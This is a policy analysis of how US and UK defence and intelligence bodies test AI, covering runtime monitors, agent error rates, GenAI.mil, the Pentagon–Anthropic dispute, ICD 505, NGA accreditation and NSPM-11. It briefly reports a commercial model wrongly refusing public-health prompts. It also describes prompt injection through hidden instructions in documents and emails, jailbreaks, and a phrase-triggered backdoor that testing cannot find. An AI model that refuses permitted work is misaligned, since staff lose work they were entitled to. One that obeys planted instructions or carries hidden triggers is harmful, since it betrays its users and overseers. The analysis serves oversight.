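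Bad sensor data can defeat even a monitor that checks height. A failed navigation unit could cause Auto GCAS to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system checks for faults and does not start a recovery if a part it depends on has failed. That is sensible with a pilot aboard, but on an uncrewed jet it would leave the untrusted controller in control of the aircraft. Fault checks are also weaker against deception. If an enemy fed the aircraft a false but plausible position, the monitor could check its path against the wrong terrain.

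Too many interventions can ruin the mission. If engineers added a 200-metre buffer to the drone in the example, the monitor would end its dive at 750 metres, perhaps before the camera got below the cloud. An enemy who learned the limits could also exploit them, such as by flying straight at a drone to make its collision monitor turn it away. Testers therefore need to count unnecessary interventions as well as broken limits, and an official still has to accept the remaining risk.

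Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a monitor where a simple controller would do the job, because a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in.

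## Testing language models and agents on military networks

A simple monitor can keep an aircraft above a minimum height, but it can't detect a wrong sentence in an intelligence summary written by a language model. Testers therefore have to find out before the model is used how often it makes such errors, across the thousands of different jobs staff will use it for.

The vehicle detector performed one task, and testers could count its right and wrong labels. An officer might use a language model for several different tasks in one morning, such as translating a captured message, shortening a forty-page report and writing a script that sorts supply requests. A good score on translation is weak evidence that the model will write a good script. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that such models have made the old approach of "test now, deploy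 forever" obsolete. They cite a 2025 benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those rates are probably out of date, but such a wide range shows why an average score is little help to someone who needs a model for a particular task.

The configuration can also change. The answer a user gets depends on the model, its standing instructions, the documents it can search and the tools it can use. An administrator who adds a folder of old field manuals can change the answers without changing the model. Many systems also choose words partly at random, so a tester who asks the same question twice may get a right answer and then a wrong one.

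Agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as email or a database. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a 50-step task without an error only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so testers have to run whole tasks to measure how often an agent succeeds. An enemy can also plant instructions in a document that an agent will read, and the agent may follow them.

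The Pentagon's manual for operational tests excludes generative AI, so most of its work on evaluating these models has happened elsewhere.

### The first trials

In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima under the CDAO to look for uses of generative AI and study its risks. It closed in December 2024, and a new cell meant to speed up adoption took over.

The CDAO also tried crowdsourced red-teaming, in which a large group of ordinary users looks for faults. In a pilot the department announced in January 2025, the CDAO worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs such exercises. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on two possible tasks in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They recorded more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The CDAO planned to turn the results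 into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors.

The exercise was a good way to learn what to measure. The participants knew the work, and a doctor will notice a missing allergy that a software engineer would miss. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from 800 findings without knowing how many attempts produced them, and the findings may range in severity from a clumsy phrase to a dangerous dose.

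Red teams nearly always find flaws in language models. Users can often prompt a model to bypass its restrictions, planted text can redirect it, and it may state an invented fact as confidently as a true one. A report that a red team "broke" a model is therefore not very informative by itself. Officials need to know how much effort the attack took, whether it works repeatedly, and what the model could then have done.

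### A platform with 60,000 agents

GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. By May 2026 it had more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 deployed agents, according to *Written Statement for the Record* by the CDAO's chief, Stanley (2026). The programme had trained just over 30,000 people, or about one for every 40 users.

Some of these agents give advice on the law of armed conflict, and Stanley told Congress that they were replacing static manuals. A lawyer can check a manual once for all its readers, but an agent writes a new answer to each question, and the soldier who asks may be the only person who reads it.

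A tester who spent one working day on each of the 60,000 agents would need about 240 years. Most of the agents probably do routine office work, so testers could sensibly rank them by the harm a mistake could cause and test only the few at the top. Stanley's statement does not describe a method for evaluating them.

Some managers are pushing staff hard to use AI. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that staff may not bring in work they have not run through AI at least once. Another complained that GenAI.mil could not access an email inbox and did not let them build agents, and estimated that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems. The complaint about agents seems inconsistent with Stanley's figure, so access may vary between offices.

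That official loses a lot of time to the restrictions, but they are also a safeguard, because a model that cannot open an inbox will not follow instructions that an enemy has hidden in an email.

### What testers can do in thirty days

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. Hegseth's strategy, published by the Department of War (2026), makes this a primary criterion for buying models and lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".

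The strategy also gave the CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". Hegseth wanted to exclude models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers. Such a benchmark might detect a model that slants its account of a political dispute, but it would not test whether the model copies a map reference correctly.

Automated question sets can easily be run within a month. A model can answer 3,000 questions in hours, and that is about the number of trials without a failure needed to show 99.9 per cent reliability. Open-ended answers take longer to mark, but at five minutes each, six people could mark 3,000 in about a week. Someone must have written the questions beforehand and kept them secret, as with the detector's independent test set.

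Testers can also check the security of the hosting, repeat old attacks, and look for tasks on which the new model does worse than its predecessor. They cannot simply count disagreements between the two models, as they could with the detector, because two correct summaries may share few words.

Trials with ordinary users are much harder to fit in. Testers have to find a unit, teach it to use the tool, watch it work and work out which of the unit's decisions were wrong. Users may also take months to start trusting the tool too much, so a 30-day trial could miss it.

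The one-month target for approving a new model applies whether the model will draft memos or rank military targets. A month is probably enough for drafting memos if a standing team has its questions ready, but it is too short to establish that the model can rank targets.

Hegseth argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Delay does carry risks, because a new model may make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, and users who wait six months for a full evaluation could spend those months with the worse tool. Kane and Chaudhry reply that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, because troops stop trusting a model whose faults nobody has identified and then work around it.

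The department could reconcile the two positions by releasing a new model for office work within the month. In targeting tools, it could run the new model alongside the old one, without acting on the new model's output, until the testers have enough cases.

### Eight vendors to test

On 1 May 2026 the department expanded the list of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry write that the list grew from one company to eight, but the Breaking Defense report they link to counted seven.

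Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with its vendor, because the leader in the field changes every month. Having several models also makes differential testing possible. If two models give different locations for a battalion based on the same report, an analyst can recheck it.

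But each additional vendor adds work for testers. If eight vendors each release four models a year and each evaluation takes the full 30 days, testers will have two or three evaluations running at any time. With one vendor, they would be busy for four months of the year. The work also grows with the number of uses, since testing eight models on 50 kinds of task means covering 400 combinations.

Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not added evaluation infrastructure, staff or legal capacity to match. The presidential memorandum of June 2026, which also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, calls for reliable and controllable AI. Kane and Chaudhry say it names no office to check this and provides no money for the work. DOT&E is an unlikely candidate after its 2025 staff cuts.

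### The dispute with Anthropic

The expansion followed a dispute with the company that had been the only vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, mostly from facts that neither side contests.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026 Anthropic had the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers permitted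 foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's January strategy then required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days.

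Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused in a public statement on 26 February, and called the threats contradictory because the department was treating it as both a danger and essential.

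The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 2 March Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the label. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

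The formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

Because the department had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The district court in California blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation and gave weight to the country's active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

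On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. Lin also held that the first law covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open insistence on contract terms. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department had used one from Michael.

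The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the second designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two rulings concern different statutes, so the second did not overturn the first.

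Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree to rehear it. The second designation was therefore still in force at the last report before December.

By then, the military had mostly stopped using Anthropic's models. Michael told Vincent in September that about 90 per cent of classified work had been moved off them and that the Maven Smart System had switched months earlier. Other parts of the government continued to talk with Anthropic about using its newer Mythos model for cyber defence.

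### Who may limit a model's use

The department mainly argues that elected leaders and commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier's restrictions give the supplier a veto. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's negotiators told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Few commanders would accept a tool on those terms. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a policy institute that sided with the department, similarly argues that a vendor creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

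Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions. It said that it based its two limits on knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans when they wrote existing surveillance law. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The veto was weaker in practice than the word suggests, because the restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see what the department asked Claude to do. Claude would still have answered an officer who broke the policy, and the company could object only afterwards, if it found out.

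Nobody disputes that the department may buy from another company, and Lin's ruling confirms it. The courts split over whether the government may label a domestic company a security risk after such a disagreement. A commander could not learn from either outcome whether Claude is good enough for the uses in question.

### Whose tests cover a military use?

Anthropic gave two easily confused accounts of its evidence. Amodei told the department that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. In its complaint, as quoted by longform.social, the company said that "Anthropic has never tested Claude for those uses".

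A developer may know from general tests that a model sometimes invents facts and mishandles unusual cases, and conclude without a battlefield trial that it should not choose targets alone. But Anthropic did not have a measured failure rate for an autonomous weapon that used Claude. It instead relied on the rule that people who want to use a system for something dangerous must first show that it works.

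Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, but their silence does not show how their models would perform in tests. Michael reported that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. This feedback is useful for judging convenience, but the department has not published the three models' error rates on the same targeting tasks.

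Before the department approves a new Claude model for operational use, its evaluators and outside cloud providers check the model's security and test it on prompts that imitate real work. They compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not perform or supervise the evaluation. This account comes from an Anthropic executive's sworn declaration, which does not include pass marks or results. The government did not rebut the declaration and relied on it in one of its own arguments.

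The evidence is split between the developer, which knows how it trained the model and what went wrong in training, and the department, which knows what its staff ask and whether the answers were right. On classified networks, the developer sees none of the department's evidence. If Claude Gov repeatedly confuses two types of radar, Anthropic will learn of it only if someone in the department notices and reports it.

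The commercial version of Claude and Claude Gov also have different safeguards. The commercial version has training that steers its behaviour, a monitor that can sometimes intervene in real time, and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot change what the model does. A safety test of the commercial product with its monitor switched on would therefore overstate the protection on a classified network.

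Safeguards can also cause failures. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. A refusal that is only a nuisance in an office could be serious during an operation, so testers of a military version need to count wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers.

Removing a restriction from a contract does not change the model, so the old test results stay valid. But they do not cover the newly permitted use, and somebody has to test that use before troops rely on it. If a developer retrains the model to refuse less, even the old results are in doubt. Contract language allowing "any lawful use" settles who may decide to use the model but does not assign the testing to anyone.

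### Could a test find sabotage?

In the memorandum, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and that the model could "drift" as the company fed it new data. The undisputed evidence was that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, which stays the same until the department replaces it.

The government then shifted its argument to the next version, which a hostile developer could secretly train to misbehave. Testing is a poor defence against this. Suppose the bad behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a particular five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible phrases, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years.

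Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the D.C. Circuit majority, called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao was right that inspection has limits, but they apply to every vendor's model. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, and relied instead on a loss of trust in the company. The models from the vendors that replaced Anthropic are also hard to inspect, and a 30-day deadline leaves little time to work on the problem.

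### What Congress requires

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025. Section 1533 requires the department to set up a team from across its offices by June 2026, produce a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and assess its major AI systems by January 2028.

Hegseth's strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing rules unless they come from statute, so it cannot waive Section 1533. The weak point is timing, because the framework is due about 17 months after Hegseth set the 30-day target, and by then vendors will probably have replaced every model that was on the classified networks when the target began.

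The older law on operational testing has limited use for language models because it works by holding back full-rate production, and a language model licence has no production rate.

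## Assurance in the intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies use many of the same models as the armed forces, but they often cannot find out whether a model was right. After a missile test, engineers can inspect the target to see what the missile hit. An analyst who uses a model to judge whether a foreign government is preparing an attack may wait months to learn whether the judgement was correct, or never find out.

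### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Intelligence agencies mostly produce judgements, such as "this factory probably makes missile parts", and leads, such as the name of someone worth investigating. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no judgements in a year, and later events settle 200 of them. If 180 of those were right, the model was 90 per cent accurate on the settled questions, but its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anything from 18 per cent, if it got every unsettled question wrong, to 98 per cent, if it got them all right. The 90 per cent is a fair estimate of overall accuracy only if the settled questions resemble the unsettled ones, and the settled questions may well be easier.

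Judgements also come with a degree of confidence. If a model assigns a 70 per cent probability to each of 20 events, about 14 should happen. But even if exactly 14 do, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. An agency would need hundreds of settled forecasts to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

Testers can use experts' opinions in place of the truth. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes maps and analyses satellite imagery, expected to offer more than $700 million for help with labelling its data, according to Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024). A score against human labels measures agreement with the people who wrote them, and it can put models in the wrong order. Suppose the labels on a yes-or-no test are 90 per cent correct. A model that copies the labellers'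 habits, mistakes included, scores 100 per cent but is right only 90 per cent of the time. A better model is right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. It agrees with the labels when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86 per cent

An agency that trusted this test would buy the worse model.

A traveller whom a model confuses with a suspect may notice only that border officers keep asking questions, and will not know that there is a model to complain about. A bank, by contrast, will soon hear from customers whose accounts its software wrongly freezes. Mistakes like the traveller's will affect some people more than others. Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad, and really weird AI provisions* warns that models handle nuance poorly in languages other than English, and could flag the wrong people as threats while missing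 real ones.

Secrecy also limits who can test a model. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), applies to all US intelligence agencies. If a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, staff must by default classify its output as highly as the most sensitive of that data. A single secret file in the training data can therefore prevent university researchers from seeing the model's answers. Outsiders can test the commercial version of the same model, but not with the agency's documents or questions.

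### What the law and the directive require

In the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to issue minimum guidelines for evaluating models by 22 December 2024. The guidelines could cover when to retrain or retire a model, how to write performance targets into contracts, how to audit a model and when to test it against attack. The director must also set minimum documentation for products from outside suppliers and review all these policies every year.

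Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, about four weeks late and three days before the change of administration. ODNI's AI chief, John Beieler, had told The Washington Times (2024) that the coming rules were good practice "regardless of [the] political landscape".

Under the directive, each agency must:

- approve a model for each use or reuse, so that a model cleared for translation does not slip into choosing whom to investigate
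- assess each model's impact, and list the model in a central registry
- audit its AI periodically
- keep testing for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or at intervals the agency chooses
- give 30 days' notice of planned changes that could seriously harm another agency's work.

The last duty matters because agencies build on each other's work. If one agency retrains a translation model, a second agency that searches the translations for names may start missing people even though it has changed nothing itself.

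Staff remain responsible for conclusions they reach with AI, and must be able to challenge and reject a model's recommendations. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark, unless security prevents it. This helps guard against false confirmation, where an analyst might treat two reports that agree as independent when both came from the same model.

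The directive also requires agencies, where relevant, to design AI so that analysts can still follow two older directives. ICD 203 covers analytic standards, including bias, and ICD 206 covers how finished reports identify their sources. These standards are hard to meet with a language model. A briefer who tells a cabinet member that a country has moved its missiles has to explain how the agency knows, and a model's conclusion does not count as a source. Testers can check whether each sentence in a summary is supported by the documents it cites, even if no one ever learns whether the documents were true. Sourcing is therefore one of the few parts of an intelligence product that testers can score soon after the product is written.

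ICD 505's minimum safeguards include following ethics guidance such as the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*. In November 2024, ODNI also disclosed interim guidance on buying and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance*.

The weakness of ICD 505 is that each agency mostly checks itself. The directive provides for no equivalent of DOT&E, and an agency's own staff run the audits and choose how often to test. An agency can also waive the minimum practices for managing risk. It must report each waiver within three days to the intelligence community's AI chief, who passes the report to ODNI's civil liberties officer, but neither official has to approve the waiver.

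In December 2025, Congress added provisions to the law that require agency heads to track their AI's performance, including its "efficacy, safety, fairness" and lawfulness, as Tech Policy Press reports. Another section, listed in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, applies the community's AI policies to publicly available models that agencies host on classified networks. The community's AI chief must also set risk-based testing standards and provide secure places to test, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*.

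### How the mapping agency accredits models

NGA has the most visible scheme for judging models. It manages the development of the computer-vision models behind Maven. Its former director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told reporters that if a model helps to identify a target wrongly, the country may have to make "some sort of an apology" (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024).

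The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs a scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM (GEOINT is intelligence from imagery and maps). According to NGA (2024), it evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". NGA judges how a team built and tested its model, and does not rely only on a score. This suits models that change often, but an accredited model could still do badly on imagery its developers never thought to test.

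The developer documents the model on a "model card", a standard summary for which NGA has set criteria. NGA then decides whether to accredit the model. Whitworth (2025) announced in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that NGA had accredited two models by May 2025, one used by Maven and one developed by another intelligence agency. He promised to keep the process quick and repeatable, "not like an onerous authority-to-operate", the security approval that government software needs.

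In 2026 NGA opened the scheme to industry. Its deputy director, Brett Markham, said the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced models from scratch, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). NGA invited companies to submit computer-vision models in a campaign that ran until 21 July. Companies whose models pass the 90-day process could gain an advantage in bidding for contracts because the models count as vetted for operational use, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

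That commercial reward encourages companies to document their work, but it also makes a weak standard more harmful. Another agency may see the accreditation and skip its own tests, although ICD 505 still requires it to approve the model for its own use. NGA's announcements do not give a pass mark or an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the standard is. NGA was also judging a model that its own flagship programme uses. Congress created DOT&E because it distrusted a similar arrangement in the armed forces.

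The figures Whitworth gave for Maven in 2025 covered speed and use. Maven had 20,000 active users, and the delay in running its models had fallen by 80 per cent in a year. Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Whitworth also praised a targeting cell of 20 people that had matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

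NGA's systems produce millions of detections a day. A 1 per cent error rate would mean 10,000 mistakes in every million detections. Analysts could not check every detection, but by checking 1,000 chosen at random they could estimate that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Image detection is one of the easier intelligence tasks to assure because a second analyst can look at the same picture, whereas a judgement about what a lorry's owner intends to do with it cannot be checked that way.

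NGA may already be changing its approach. In May 2026 its new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said the agency was finishing a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026).

### The NSA's AI Security Center

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. Its AI Security Center studies whether an enemy could steal a model, tamper with it or stop it working. The June 2026 presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered defence and intelligence leaders to use the centre to partner with willing AI companies. The partners may share intelligence on threats, run joint red-team exercises and vet staff. One aim is to stop rivals from using a model's outputs to train a copy.

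Some of this cooperation may have started earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared specialists help evaluate commercial models and make them more secure. If that is right, one part of the government was working closely with the company while another had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

The NSA's role has since grown. In August its deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models and was taking a key part in a new voluntary programme for testing them, but did not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

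Security tests cover only part of what an analyst needs to know. A model that nobody can steal or poison may still mistranslate "the convoy did not leave" as "the convoy left". The NSA has many linguists and analysts who could test for such mistakes, but testing translation is a different job from testing security and needs different data.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Until June 2026, the agencies' AI rules were based on National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024 with a separate framework for managing risk. The framework banned certain uses of AI, identified "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for agencies. This summary comes from *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the change.

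NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and replaced them with four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Several duties have changed:

| Matter | 2024 framework and ICD 505 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A list of prohibited uses of AI | No detailed list; bans censorship, ideological bias and unlawful or unauthorised surveillance |
| Sensitive uses | Extra scrutiny for high-impact uses | No such category |
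| Minimum practices | A common set, which agencies can waive if they report it | No set of practices; a new governance policy due by 3 September 2026 |
| Testing | Each agency tests continuously or at intervals it chooses | "Rigorous" testing, with standard methods due by 3 October 2026 |
| Responsibility | Staff answer for conclusions they reach with AI | Commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use |

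The first row matters most for civil liberties. Banning unlawful surveillance adds little, because the law already forbids it. A list of prohibited uses can also rule out uses that are legal but that a government considers too risky.

NSPM-11 is more specific about suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially alter a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can make an exception for up to a year, for example to test a product, but its head must report it to the White House within 30 days.

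ICD 505's impact assessments and minimum practices refer to NSM-25, which no longer applies. Its registry, its audits and the staff's right to reject a model's findings do not depend on NSM-25. The laws passed by Congress also still apply, because a president cannot withdraw a statute. Under NSPM-11, agencies must revise their own rules to match the new governance policy once it comes out.

#### The order for standard test methods

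NSPM-11 gave the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to produce standard TEVV methods, but it did not set up an independent office to run the tests. Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that the memorandum names no office to check AI is therefore only partly fair.

The memorandum defines the qualities that AI systems should have. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended use. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it, and steerability is the ability to shape its behaviour towards set objectives.

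These definitions were probably easier to write for a drone than for an analyst's AI assistant. Before testers can measure how reliable a summary is, someone has to define a failure. It could be an invented fact, a missing caveat or an overconfident conclusion, and two experienced analysts might disagree about the last of these. An analyst's tool can also be too easy to steer. If a model changes its assessment because the question hints at the answer an official wants, readers get a less reliable assessment.

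There was no public sign of the methods by early December 2026. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum required them only to submit the methods to two White House officials. Those officials review them before any publication, and parts may stay classified. It is also unclear whether the government has finished the governance policy and a classified annex, which were due a month earlier. The memorandum also called for plans for a national security AI test range, subject to funding.

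#### Supporters and critics

The administration argues that the old rules slowed agencies down with "undue bureaucracy". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the national security AI memorandum as a way to give staff the best AI while making sure they use it responsibly. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomes the plans to update policy and hire more technical experts.

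The most detailed defence comes from Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer. He and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 weapons directive, argue that the government depends on models it did not build and cannot easily replace, so it needs the means to test them itself and contracts that stop suppliers from switching them off (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Under Biden, testing of the newest models was voluntary and went through a civilian standards body. Nguyen sees bringing testing in-house as a gain, but wants Congress to write the main protections into law and fund independent evaluation.

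Horowitz finds more continuity than change between the two memorandums, because both hold people responsible for what AI does. But Horowitz doubts whether this administration will carry out the policy, and whether officials who resist outside checks can make an accountability system work.

EPIC objects that NSPM-11 contains a promise to respect rights but no instructions to agencies on how to do so. EPIC also points out that the text refers to the privacy of American "citizens", although the law protects many noncitizens in the United States too. *Speed Over Caution* is more favourable to the memorandum's language on civil liberties, but finds no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce it.

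The critics are right about the text of NSPM-11. The memorandum requires an agency that keeps working with a disfavoured supplier to tell the White House within 30 days, but it sets no comparable deadline for reporting a model that wrongly flags people. The governance policy could fill this gap, since it must include reporting requirements and follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Whether NSPM-11 improves testing also depends on documents that the public has not seen. Good testing methods could give every agency a common standard, which the old system lacked, but vague ones would leave the agencies with four definitions in place of a set of minimum practices.

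### What overseers can see

Members of the congressional intelligence committees and inspectors general can read classified records, so they can check much of this themselves. An inspector general investigating a bad lead could ask which model produced it, whether the agency had approved the model for that use, what the last audit found and whether anyone had waived the usual precautions. ICD 505 requires agencies to keep records of all four. It also requires ODNI's civil liberties officer to report on AI oversight to the Director of National Intelligence at least once a year, but it does not require the report to be published.

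Legislators also know more than the public about spending. The annual intelligence law includes a classified schedule of spending that has the force of law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. Because the schedule is classified, the public cannot use it to tell whether an agency spends more on buying models or on testing them.

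In the same law, U.S. Congress (2025) told the heads of six intelligence organisations, including the CIA, the NSA and the NGA, to develop measures of how well they adopt new technology and what it does for their work. The heads must brief the committees by 18 December 2026. Each agency chooses its own measures, so one could report that 90 per cent of its analysts use AI without reporting how often the AI misled them. Legislators can ask for that figure in a closed session.

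## The United Kingdom's directive and what other militaries publish

The United Kingdom has one directive for most AI in defence, while the United States has separate rules for autonomous weapons, operational tests and intelligence work. The UK directive is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It covers drones, command tools and language models for personnel work. It also covers reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's manual for operational tests leaves out along with generative AI. It excludes search engines, predictive text on phones and low-risk office tools.

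The directive can cover this much because it contains almost no numbers. Confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, and each team works out how many tests that takes. The ministry also called much of the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply later.

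### One project under the directive

Suppose the British Army wants a reconnaissance drone like the one in the earlier examples, with a detector that labels vehicles military or civilian. A soldier checks each "military" label and can pass the vehicle's position to the artillery. The team must take legal advice at the start and apply five ethical principles:

| Principle | What the detector team has to do |
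|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Identify everyone the detector affects, including civilians and the people it helps to target, and weigh benefits against harms |
| Responsibility | Name who answers for each part of the work, such as the correctness of the training data |
| Understanding | Explain the system to each group in the detail it needs, for example by warning crews that it confuses tractors with artillery |
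| Bias and harm mitigation | Look for unwanted bias, such as a habit of labelling one region's pickup trucks as military |
| Reliability | Demonstrate that the detector is reliable, robust and secure in the conditions set for its use |

These principles can conflict. A fuller explanation of each label might help the soldier understand the detector but take too long to read while a vehicle is moving. The Ministry of Defence expects that almost every team will have to balance them. It also concedes that nobody may be able to explain why a model produced a particular output, and relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk.

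The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, and it does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It also holds that people must keep "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context. It accepts that some ideas may be impossible to deliver responsibly but thinks it much more likely that an idea can be. A team therefore starts by presuming that it can make its project acceptable.

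### Who must approve it

The team assesses the ethical risk at the outset, considering impact and likelihood together. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees all of defence, such as the investment approvals committee |
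| Moderate or Minor | The organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |

The United States refers a weapon to senior officials if it is autonomous and no exemption applies. Britain bases referral on risk, so software that sorts job applications could in principle reach a minister, even if it costs too little to need high-level financial approval. The ministry's AI policy unit also gives special attention to AI that contributes to physical attacks or is novel or contentious.

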